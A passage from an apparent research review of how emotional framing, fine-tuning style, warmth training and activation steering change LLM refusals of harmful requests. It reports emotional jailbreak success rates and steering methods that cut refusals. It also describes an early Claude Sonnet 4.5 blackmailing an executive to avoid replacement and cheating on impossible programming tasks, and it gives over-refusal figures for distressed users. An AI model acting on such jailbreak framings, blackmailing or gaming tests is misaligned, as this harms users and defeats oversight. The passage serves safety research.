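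The researchers used pairs of images and questions from a test collection that covers 13 kinds of risk. They asked each question directly and then with a reasonable-sounding excuse. They also rewrote the version with the excuse in two emotional tones, one sweet and pleading, the other irritable and rude. The unemotional excuse serves as a control that helps separate the effect of tone from that of a more innocent apparent purpose.

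On Keye-VL-8B, an open-weight model, attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time with the excuse alone, 88.5% in the sweet tone and 94.4% in the irritable one. The odds ratios relative to the excuse alone are about 5.8 and 12.7, far larger than the effect of stressful stories in the ten-model experiment. However, the emotion here was in the request itself, and the model already failed more than half the time without it. The effect also grew as the researchers made the emotional language more intense.

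These models display their reasoning, so Xun and colleagues could check whether Keye-VL-8B had identified the danger in the image. When it had, it gave harmful help 23.1% of the time if asked directly and 95.9% of the time if asked in the irritable tone. The second figure is about the same as the model's overall ASR in that tone, so identifying the danger gave almost no protection. This is evidence against the simplest version of policy reasoning, in which a model refuses once it has identified a risk, but it doesn't rule out training a model to act on the risks it identifies.

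Flattery is a less obvious explanation. Rudeness worked better than sweetness on Keye-VL-8B, although a model that tends to please users might respond to both. The results also varied between models. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of GLM-4.1V-9B's replies from 0 to 5, giving 4.71 for the excuse alone and 4.26 for the sweet version.

Some of the "harmful" answers may also have been fairly ordinary. In the sweet tone, Keye-VL-8B had attack success rates of over 99% for health and financial advice, its highest, and a reply in those categories can break a policy without helping anyone hurt people. But the rates for illegal activity and physical harm were still about 80%.

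Xun and colleagues didn't vary training to test their explanation, but their results on a second test collection allow a rough check. Three of the reasoning models appear to be retrained versions of ordinary models they also tested.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning version | ASR, sweet tone | ASR, irritable tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MM-Eureka-Qwen | 85.7% → 81.4% | 88.5% → 83.8% |
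| InternVL2.5 | MM-Eureka-InternVL | 70.9% → 75.6% | 73.6% → 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2 Vision | LLaVA-CoT | 76.3% → 90.7% | 71.6% → 85.6% |

The ordinary models were already very vulnerable, so the weakness doesn't depend on a separate reasoning stage. Reasoning training slightly lowered the attack success rate in one pair, slightly raised it in another and raised it considerably in the third. On the same collection, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gave harmful help less than 10% of the time in either tone, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o. That would fit the claim that alignment training protects models if OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason about its safety policy, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

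### Training on a style

Experiments that retrain one model in several ways are much better evidence about training. Xiao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran such an experiment on writing styles. They took 2,134 harmful requests and removed any words that only set the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful help more often when those words were present. The effect did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

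Part of this difference may be an artefact, since a bare phrase doesn't clearly ask for anything. The OLMo models provide a better clue, because wording that led them to give harmful help was more common in their instruction data than wording that didn't. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate a familiar style with harmless requests, and so are more likely to help when a harmful request uses that style.

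Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, after filtering out any replies about safety. In one version every instruction asked for a list, and in another every instruction asked for a poem. All the training weakened refusals somewhat, but the attack success rate rose most sharply when harmful requests came in the same style as the training instructions. Adding plain instructions to the training data largely prevented this sharper rise.

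A larger experiment used 10,000 instructions per style and added a small number of safety examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests for poems after training on harmless ones.

| Model | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | 50 safety examples in poem style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
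| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Each row starts from one model, so neither architecture nor release policy can account for the differences within it. Fifty examples, only 0.5% of the number of style instructions, prevented the whole increase in ASR when their style matched. This strongly supports the idea behind the protective version, that refusals protect best in the contexts where a model was trained to give them. A method that limits how far training can change the opening words of a reply also kept the ASR almost level, though it made the models worse at learning to write poems.

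Xiao and colleagues didn't test an emotional style. If their result carries over, fine-tuning a companionship app on affectionate chats should make it more likely to grant harmful requests made affectionately, and a few dozen affectionate refusals should undo most of this effect. But emotion may behave differently from a request for a poem, because it conveys information about the user as well as the form of the conversation. It also comes in many more varieties, which fifty examples might not cover.

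### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute ran the most careful test of whether warmth causes models to give in. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

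The warm models made more factual errors than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions with no added context. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning as such wasn't the problem.

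The damaging version predicts more than a general decline. It predicts that warmth training does extra harm when the user is emotional. If $w$ and $o$ are the failure rates of the warm and original models, the extra harm is

$$D = (w_{\text{sad}} - o_{\text{sad}}) - (w_{\text{plain}} - o_{\text{plain}}).$$

For factual errors, $D$ is about $11.9 - 7.4 = 4.5$ points. This is direct experimental evidence that training for warmth can make a model more sensitive to sadness.

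But the warm and original models refused harmful requests on AdvBench at similar rates, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth may damage accuracy without weakening safety in general. Two features of the design make this less reassuring. The researchers made refusals one of six equally sampled types of conversation, so training included warm refusals throughout. AdvBench requests are also very blunt, and the researchers added emotional statements to the factual questions but not to these requests. The study therefore doesn't measure $D$ for harmful requests, which is the figure that matters most for emotional jailbreaks.

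Cheung and Yang used the same warmth training on four small models and tested them on 300 harmful requests. They also made the users in the training conversations blunt and sceptical, leaving the replies unchanged in one condition and making them warm and calming in another.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt users | Blunt users, warm and calming replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
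| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, warmth training weakens safety, but here it raised the attack success rate on two models and lowered it on the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama's starting rate of nearly 96% suggests it was a base model with little or no safety training, so it had hardly any refusals to lose. Mistral had been trained to follow instructions, yet it also became less likely to comply.

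Other emotional data did more damage. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about people's feelings, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 40% to 75% and Mistral-7B's from 60% to 88%. Training on emotional-support conversations raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only to 55% and lowered Mistral-7B's to 44%. The effect of "empathetic" training evidently depends on the data, and what the people in the conversations do for each other may matter more than how kindly they speak.

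The scoring makes all of these figures uncertain. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 typical refusal phrases. A model that responded to a dangerous request with sympathy and no useful information would therefore count as jailbroken, and training on empathetic conversations might well produce such replies. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B also scored about 40% in two of their experiments and 51% in the third, although it should have been the same model in all three. That eleven-point gap is larger than the model's rise attributed to warmth in the table.

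The condition with blunt users left the replies unchanged, yet all four models became safer. Cheung and Yang suggest that ordinary conversations teach a model to associate warmth with compliance, and that less accommodating users break the association. Xiao and colleagues' result might have suggested the opposite outcome, since the test requests were direct too. The two studies used different models, data and scoring, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

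Both warmth studies used only a few thousand examples, whereas developers train on far more. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that the choice of fine-tuning objective has little effect on safety in small training runs but becomes a main influence on resistance to attacks as training grows. Small experiments could therefore underestimate how much a developer's training can harm or protect a model's safety.

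### Training for agreeableness

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* that training a model to be more agreeable made it harder to jailbreak, the opposite of what we would expect if agreeableness were the weakness. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", that described a lack of conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability. None of the statements mentioned a harmful request.

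The training also included an adversary inside the network. For each statement, the adversary looked for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations $h$ that would push it towards agreeing. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights $\theta$ so that it would disagree anyway. In outline, they solved

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(h_i+\delta_i,\; y_i),$$

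where $y_i$ is the reply that disagrees, $L$ measures how far the model is from giving it, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

The attack success rate fell to nearly zero on plain HarmBench requests and under five kinds of jailbreak, with little loss on tests of general ability. Over-refusal increased moderately, with the model refusing 66% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 53%. A standard form of the same training, which used thousands of harmful prompts, raised that figure to 99%.

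This seems to contradict Liu and Lin, whose agreeable characters were the easiest to manipulate, but the two studies use "agreeable" differently. Liu and Lin's Sycophant defers to whoever is talking, while Merzouk and colleagues' statements are largely about treating people decently. A developer might be able to train a model to care about others without training it to obey them.

The personality traits may not explain the fall in attack success rate (ASR), though. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed the training, so that the model endorsed bad traits and rejected good ones, the ASR also fell eventually. Randomly shuffled answers and statements about unrelated traits had the same effect. These versions badly damaged the model's general ability, and a damaged model may fail to give harmful help because it can't give much help of any kind. The relevant traits therefore made the training less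 destructive, but a low ASR alone doesn't show that the model's character improved. In the successful version, the model also practised only disagreement, which may have carried over to refusing. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal directions for disagreeing and refusing.

None of the five jailbreak methods was designed to apply emotional pressure. Qwen3-8B would be a good model for testing that kind of pressure, since it had the largest odds ratio under stress in the ten-model experiment. If training for emotional stability works as its name suggests, Qwen3-8B should be less affected by the same stories after retraining.

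### What pretraining contributes

Alignment training starts from a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which frightened people get help and people under pressure often give in. Liu and Lin conclude that models inherit human weaknesses from pretraining and that alignment then strengthens those weaknesses. They offer this as theory, and they tested only models that had already gone through alignment training.

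In a more modest version of this argument, Ibrahim and colleagues expected warm language to bring accommodating behaviour with it because the two occur together in human text. One of their controls fits this idea. When they instructed three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy fell in a similar way, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. The association between warmth and accommodating behaviour must therefore already have been present in those models, but it is unclear from this control whether it came from pretraining or from the developers' own alignment training.

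A direct test would remove many examples of people yielding to emotional pressure from the pretraining data, train a second model on the remainder, and give both models the same alignment training. Comparing a base model with its aligned version would take less compute. Attack success rate is a poor measure here, because a base model that answers 96% of harmful requests has almost no room to get worse. Factual questions would work better, since researchers could measure how often each version abandons a correct answer when the user is upset.

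Cheung and Yang provide a hint from inside the networks. They estimated one direction in each model's activations for warmth, $\mathbf{v}_w$, and another for complying with harmful requests, $\mathbf{v}_c$, both scaled to length one. The cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \mathbf{v}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_c,$$

is 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they are the same. Its average size was 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B, the apparent base model, and below 0.08 in the other three models, which had already been through alignment training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 3,000 warm conversations cut the figure to 0.03.

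This suggests that pretraining links warmth to compliance and that later training, even for warmth, weakens the link. That is nearly the reverse of Liu and Lin's account, in which alignment strengthens what pretraining began. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers defined the compliance direction using requests that Llama-3.1-8B had answered or refused, which may have inflated that model's figure.

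Even if pretraining is the original source of the weakness, it may not explain why some models are more vulnerable than others. Developers draw on much the same public writing, so their models should all inherit roughly the same weakness. Pretraining could account for the differences only if developers' selections of text differ in ways that affect this weakness.

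## Whether emotion weakens refusals or strengthens them

All three explanations assume that emotional text weakens refusals. The stress experiment supports this, since stressful stories made both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B more likely to help with harmful requests. In November 2026, Miao and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for the same two models. When users expressed distress, the models still almost never helped with harmful requests, and they refused harmless requests more often. Those refusals rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B.

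If emotion can make a model either more or less likely to refuse, then sensitivity to emotion and vulnerability to emotional jailbreaks are different properties and may have different causes.

### Two experiments on the same models

| | Stress experiment | User-distress experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of the emotion | System prompt | User's message, before the request |
| Emotional text | Story of about 200 tokens | A sentence or two about the user's feelings |
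| Comparison | Neutral text | A matching statement of calm |
| Harmful requests | 520 from AdvBench | 128 from JailbreakBench, XSTest and HarmBench |
| Harmless requests | None | 128 from JailbreakBench, XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | Granite Guardian for harmful help, a phrase rule for refusals |

Both results could be correct. Kuznetsov and colleagues sent no harmless requests, so they couldn't have seen over-refusal, and Miao and colleagues sent too few harmful requests to measure small changes in compliance.

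Miao and colleagues wrote 48 pairs of opening statements, such as "My stomach feels at ease while I describe this" and a version in which the stomach is knotted with anxiety. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. Pairing the statements controls well for wording. But the experiment compares distressed users with users who claim to be calm, so it can't show whether distress makes refusals more likely or calm makes them less likely.

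The harmful side of the result rests on 128 requests per model. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on none of them in either condition, and Qwen3-8B on none when the user was calm and one when the user was distressed. If Qwen3-8B had the same failure rates as in the stress experiment, 1.25% after neutral text and 3.77% after stressful stories, the expected counts would be

$$128 \times 0.0125 = 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 128 \times 0.0377 \approx 4.8.$$

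If there were no failures in the calm condition, an exact test at the 5% level would detect a difference only with at least six failures under distress. Across all the counts those two rates could produce, the test has only about an 11% chance of detecting the rise. The experiment would therefore usually miss an effect as large as the one stress had on Qwen3-8B.

The single failure does tell us something about the level. If the true rate under distress were 3.77%, the chance of seeing one failure or none would be

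$$0.9623^{128} + 128 \times 0.0377 \times 0.9623^{127} \approx 0.04.$$

Qwen3-8B probably failed less often here than after stressful stories, but its failure rate could still have tripled from a lower starting point.

The two experiments' results for Llama-3.1-8B differ even without distressing text. One found a 6.44% failure rate after neutral text, while the other found no failures in 128 requests, which would have a chance of about one in 5,000 at that rate. Differences in the requests and in the judges may each explain part of the gap. Sun and colleagues, using a third classifier, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 86.5% of HarmBench requests, whereas Miao and colleagues recorded no harmful help on any of their 64 HarmBench requests. A reply that isn't a refusal can still give no harmful help, but a gap this large suggests that the judges apply different standards. Running the judges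 on the same replies would show how much of the difference comes from scoring.

### Sympathy in place of an answer

The rise in over-refusal is also less certain than the percentages make it look, because they are averages over the three sources of requests and the underlying counts are small. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 22 of 128 to 25, which could easily be chance. The rise on Qwen3-8B, from 8 to 27, is unlikely to be chance.

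Even the Qwen3-8B figure is partly a result of how the replies were scored. Miao and colleagues' rule counted any reply that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if an answer followed. A sympathetic reply to an anxious user might well open that way. When they classified the replies to distressed users more carefully, they found that Qwen3-8B had left 18 requests unanswered, explicitly refusing eight and offering comfort instead of an answer in the other ten. At least nine of the 27 apparent refusals therefore contained an answer.

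The paper doesn't report the same classification for calm users. If the eight replies the rule flagged for those users were the only genuine failures, unanswered requests rose from 8 to 18, about half the increase the rule recorded. That would still be a substantial effect. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote a story about a character who uses heroin when the user was calm. When the user was anxious, it refused and suggested a support group.

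Models more often comforted the user without answering when the distress was part of the request itself. Miao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the distressed messages without the separate opening statement. Llama-3.1-8B then gave comfort but no answer to 34 of 124 harmless requests, and Qwen3-8B did so for 36. Each model gave harmful help on two of 122 harmful requests. A comforting reply that contains no instructions lowers the attack success rate even if the model's tendency to refuse hasn't changed, so some of the protection that distress appears to provide may come from these replies rather than from more refusals.

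In a further test, Qwen3-8B first restated each distressed request in neutral words and then answered the restatement. Harmful help rose from one of 128 requests to twelve. The restatement itself, which probably made some requests sound more innocent, explains the increase better than a protective effect of emotion does, because the model gave no harmful help when the original wording had a calm opening.

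Miao and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the two models. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from the activations just before the reply, which gave them a direction $w$ pointing towards refusal. Each request then has a score

$$q(h) = \frac{w^{\top}h}{\sigma},$$

where $h$ is the model's activations and $\sigma$ is the spread of calm requests along that direction. Distress raised the average score of harmless requests by 0.16 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 on Qwen3-8B. It changed the score of harmful requests by only −0.04 and +0.01. On both models, the gap between harmful and harmless requests narrowed by about 0.20.

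This could reconcile the two experiments. If emotional text makes it harder for a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the model could both refuse more harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones. Its responses to requests nearest the dividing line would change first, and most blatantly harmful requests would be too far from the line to be affected. The narrowing was small, though, and nearly all of it came from the harmless requests. It is also unknown whether stressful stories have a similar effect.

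There is some evidence that the shift towards refusal causes the extra refusals. Miao and colleagues estimated the average shift $v$ within a set of refusal-related directions and subtracted it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \rho v.$$

At its natural size ($\rho = 1$), this push cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of distressed users from 22.92% to 18.75%. On Llama-3.1-8B it changed the outcome of about one request. The recommended method, EmoRSS, uses a push ten times as large on Qwen3-8B and twenty times as large on Llama-3.1-8B. It brought refusals down to 7.29% on both models, but Qwen3-8B gave four harmful answers instead of one. On Llama-3.1-8B it also cut refusals for calm users from 18.23% to 4.17%. At that strength, the method is mostly a general push against refusing, so its success is weak evidence of how emotion had affected refusals.

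### Directions for valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues divide emotion into valence and arousal, which could matter because distress varies in both. A frightened person and a grieving one are both unhappy, but the frightened person is more agitated. If the two dimensions affect refusals differently, experiments that use different kinds of distress could get opposite results.

To find the dimensions inside a model, Sun and colleagues started with 211,225 short texts that carried labels for 27 emotions or for neutral. They ran the texts through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. Subtracting the neutral average gave one vector per emotion:

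$$\mathbf{v}_e = \overline{\mathbf{h}}_e - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B rated each emotion word for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to +1. It gave fear a valence of −0.70 and an arousal of 0.80, and sadness a valence of −0.80 and an arousal of −0.60.

Finally, they looked for the directions that best matched those ratings. They described each emotion vector by its coordinates along the main ways in which the 27 vectors differ from one another, and fitted weights $\beta$ to predict the ratings $y$ from the coordinates $Z$:

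$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \|Z\beta - y\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2.$$

The second term discourages extreme weights. The researchers fitted one direction for valence and another for arousal, then made the two perpendicular. Positions along these directions correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

The valence direction also did well on new material, where its correlation with human ratings of 44,728 words reached 0.71. The correlation for the arousal direction was only 0.23. Single words are a hard test of arousal because it depends heavily on context, and pushing a model along the arousal direction did make its writing more agitated without changing how pleasant it was. Still, the arousal direction is less well established than the valence direction, even though it matters more for refusals.

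### The opening words of a refusal

Steering along the arousal direction changed how often Llama-3.1-8B refused HarmBench requests. The middle column below gives the probability that a reply would begin with a word typical of refusals.

| Push along arousal | Probability of a refusal opening | Requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
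| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Steering in random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 points. The fall to 5% at a strength of 0.45 is weaker evidence, because between 29% and 71% of the output under arousal steering at that strength was abnormal text, compared with less than 2% at strengths up to 0.20.

Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to a reply's opening words, since the rest of the reply tends to follow from them. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were very uniform, and 77.1% of them began with "I can't", which never opened a helpful reply. "Here" opened 19.1% of the helpful replies. In the network's final layer, the vectors for refusal words lie slightly towards the unpleasant and calm side of the emotional plane, and those for helpful words towards the pleasant side.

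To test whether these words matter, Sun and colleagues recorded the scores the model gave 21 of them as possible first words of its reply, then held those scores fixed for the rest of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same with 21 random words changed nothing. The researchers conclude that a refusal depends on the model's ability to keep adjusting the scores of these words as it writes.

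The test is weaker than it appears. For a harmful request, "I" starts with a very high score, and keeping the score there pushes the model to write "I" again at every step. This could garble the reply, and a classifier might then not count it as a refusal. The control doesn't rule this out because its random words start with low scores. A better control would use words that start with equally high scores but have nothing to do with refusing.

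Sun and colleagues also report that the effect of steering collapsed when they held the first-word scores fixed, but their figures don't show this. A push of 0.10 towards calm raised refusals from 86.5% to 90.0% normally, and from 26.0% to 44.0% with the scores held. The odds ratio rose from about 1.4 to 2.2. Steering could still have acted through the scores before the researchers froze them, so the proposal may be right, but other routes could be involved. The researchers say they don't claim it is the only mechanism.

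Other work suggests that emotion plays a fairly minor part in weakening refusals. Sun and colleagues compared their plane with a refusal direction that earlier researchers found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. The two are almost perpendicular, at 86.5 degrees. Steering along the refusal direction at a strength of 0.30 cut refusals to 2.0%, compared with 59.5% when steering along arousal.

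### Why arousal explains only part of the conflict

Arousal would explain why the two prompt experiments had different results if stressful stories raised it in the model's activations and users' statements of distress lowered it. But Miao and colleagues deliberately chose statements of high-arousal distress, describing racing thoughts and tense bodies, and still saw more refusals. If the arousal explanation is right, those statements must not have raised arousal in the model's activations.

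Emotional text doesn't always move activations as a reader would expect. Sun and colleagues put 15 negative sentences, such as "Your career is completely ruined", before requests to Llama-3.1-8B. All of them moved its activations towards unpleasant and calm, and the sentence with the largest shift raised refusals by 30%. This agrees with the arousal account and with Miao and colleagues' results. However, most of the sentences describe loss or isolation, which people also tend to associate with low arousal, so the results may not hold for panicked text.

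Sun and colleagues added the vectors for six whole emotions to Llama-3.1-8B, rather than the arousal direction alone. Each of the six increased refusals, which is harder to explain.

| Emotion added, at strength 0.30 | Valence | Arousal | HarmBench requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 86.5% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 95.5% |
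| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 97.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 98.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 98.5% |

The researchers attribute such results to each emotion's mix of valence and arousal. That might explain anger or disgust, where unpleasantness could outweigh arousal, but it doesn't explain excitement. The model rated excitement as both very pleasant and very aroused, so it should have made refusals much less likely.

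How they built the directions may explain this. They subtracted the average of the 27 emotion vectors before looking for valence and arousal, which removed whatever all the emotions have in common relative to neutral text. If the presence of emotion makes refusals more likely, the six vectors would include that effect and the arousal direction would not. A real emotional prompt contains both the general presence of emotion and arousal, so its overall effect would depend on which was stronger. This would fit the results on user distress, but the stressful stories would need an unusually strong arousal effect to outweigh the general one.

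The stress experiment gives little support to the arousal explanation. According to Sun and colleagues' results, calmer activations should strengthen refusals, yet relaxation exercises gave no more protection than neutral text. But the models already refused more than 98% of those requests, which left little room to improve. The depression questionnaire was the best predictor of harmful help, although people associate depression more with low arousal than high. But its odds ratio was only slightly higher than that of momentary anxiety (1.195 versus 1.194).

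A comparison among the ten stress texts is a bigger problem for the arousal account, which predicts that more arousing texts will lead to harmful help more often. The momentary anxiety questionnaire is the closest to a measure of arousal, and its scores have a correlation of about −0.78 with attack success, so texts that produced higher anxiety scores tended to lead to harmful help less often. This could be a quirk of the stories, since the ten texts are based on only five and their anxiety scores are close together.

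*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models that accept speech, using harmful instructions spoken with different emotions and at different intensities. Medium intensity was often the riskiest, so risk didn't simply rise with intensity. Arousal could still affect these models, perhaps in a way that reverses when the emotion becomes extreme.

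A direct test should be fairly easy, because all three research groups studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers could run the stressful stories and the statements of distress through the same model and measure how far each moves it along the arousal direction. Testing both kinds of text in both positions, with harmful and harmless requests, would also separate the effect of the story from that of the system prompt.

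### The user's emotion and the assistant's

Who appears to feel an emotion may matter as much as which emotion it is. The best evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write roughly 205,000 short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged its activations, subtracted the average across emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The main differences between the vectors correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66).

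They then built vectors from conversations in which the two speakers felt different things. The model represented the current speaker's emotion in one set of directions and the other speaker's in a second, nearly perpendicular set. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant. In another test, they measured emotion at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply, and the two readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. By the second reading, activity in the vector for "loving" had mostly replaced the user's anger or fear, which fits a caring reply.

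A user's statement of distress should therefore have a different effect from distress that the model attributes to the character it is playing. System prompts often describe that character, and the stressful stories are written in the first person. The stories might have made fear part of the assistant's role, while the users in Miao and colleagues' experiment only called for sympathy. This explanation fits the conflicting results better than arousal does, but it is untested. Neither experiment used Anthropic's models, and nobody has measured which speaker's emotion the stories activate.

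Sofroniew and colleagues show that emotion in the assistant's role can weaken restraint. In one test, the assistant learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. A small push along the vector for "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and an equal push towards "calm" cut it to zero. On impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest push towards it. The text often showed no sign of emotion when the model cheated.

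These failures occurred under pressure on a task, and the researchers didn't measure how steering affects refusals of harmful requests. They did observe, however, that in transcripts from training, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests. It was also active while the model reasoned about a request to get young, low-income players to spend more on a gambling-like game, which it then refused. Anger is a high-arousal emotion, so at least one form of arousal accompanies refusal in Claude, although this doesn't show that it causes refusal.

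Other results also don't fit a single rule based on arousal. A push away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the transcripts showed fewer moral reservations, so some kinds of agitation seem to restrain the model. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. A push towards calm made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whatever the facts. Sun and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where a push towards calm cut agreement with the user's stated view on political questions from 78% to 61%. The models, tests and vectors all differ, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

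### What shared emotional directions imply for the three explanations

Similar emotional directions appear in many models, including Claude, Llama and Qwen. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found significant agreement with human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Claude is proprietary and the others are open-weight, so a model can have this structure whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

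Emotion representations form before alignment training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports replicating Anthropic's findings in the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has had no alignment training. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own base model. Emotion vector activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. But post-training moved the assistant towards subdued states such as "brooding" and "gloomy", and away from lively ones such as "exuberant" and "spiteful".

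In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal words lie in the unpleasant, calm region. If the same is true of Claude, its training may have made refusals more likely partly by making the assistant more subdued. Developers might do this to different degrees, so alignment training could make models differ even when they share the same emotional directions. So far the comparison covers only one developer's model, and it doesn't connect the change to refusals.

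Architecture could still affect how a model uses these directions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found clear valence directions in two small open-weight models, but at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B they were strong in the early layers and faded later, while in Apertus-8B they appeared only from the middle layers on. The two models also differ in training, so architecture may not be the cause. Arousal was harder to find in both. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 using stories Gemma wrote, but stayed below 0.21 using stories from Apertus. A comparison of how models respond to arousal therefore depends partly on the text researchers use to define it.

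Sun and colleagues' three models differ greatly in how they respond to steering. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B needed steering about seven times as strong as Llama-3.1-8B did for comparable changes. At a strength of 3.0, both still refused 67% of HarmBench requests, down from 89.5%. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two Qwen models behaved alike and Llama-3.1-8B is about as large as the smaller one. Release policy and mixture-of-experts layers don't explain it either, because all three are dense, open-weight transformers. The remaining explanations are finer details of design, pretraining data and alignment training, or simply the scale of each network's activations, since steering of the same strength disturbs larger activations less.

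Qwen3-8B seemed less sensitive to arousal than Llama-3.1-8B under internal steering, but it responded more strongly to emotional text in prompts. Stressful stories multiplied its odds of giving harmful help by a larger factor. Distressed users also produced 19 more apparent refusals from Qwen3-8B, compared with only three more from Llama-3.1-8B.

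## Whether resistance carries over from one emotional framing to another

Either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B could seem more sensitive to emotion, depending on how researchers applied it. One cause might explain most of the differences between models if the same ones resisted well whether the emotion came in a story, a rewritten request or a user's persuasion. But if the order of the models changes with the framing, there is no single "emotional vulnerability" for architecture, training or release policy to explain.

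Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation of 1 means that two framings put the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Researchers can rank models by how often they give harmful help under a framing or by how much the framing increases that rate.

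### Sixteen models and eleven styles

Panda and Rai took 200 requests from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They put every request into eleven styles, first with fixed templates and then with natural-sounding rewrites by GPT-4.1. On HarmBench, the average ASR across the sixteen models was 10.4% for the plain requests, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the rewrites. The last two figures probably count a request as a success if it worked in any of the eleven styles. In the table, "neutralised" means that GPT-4.1 restated the rewritten request in neutral wording before it went to the model being tested.

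| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, rewritten | HarmBench, neutralised | MultiJail, rewritten | JailbreakHub, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 15.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 16.7% | 60.9% |
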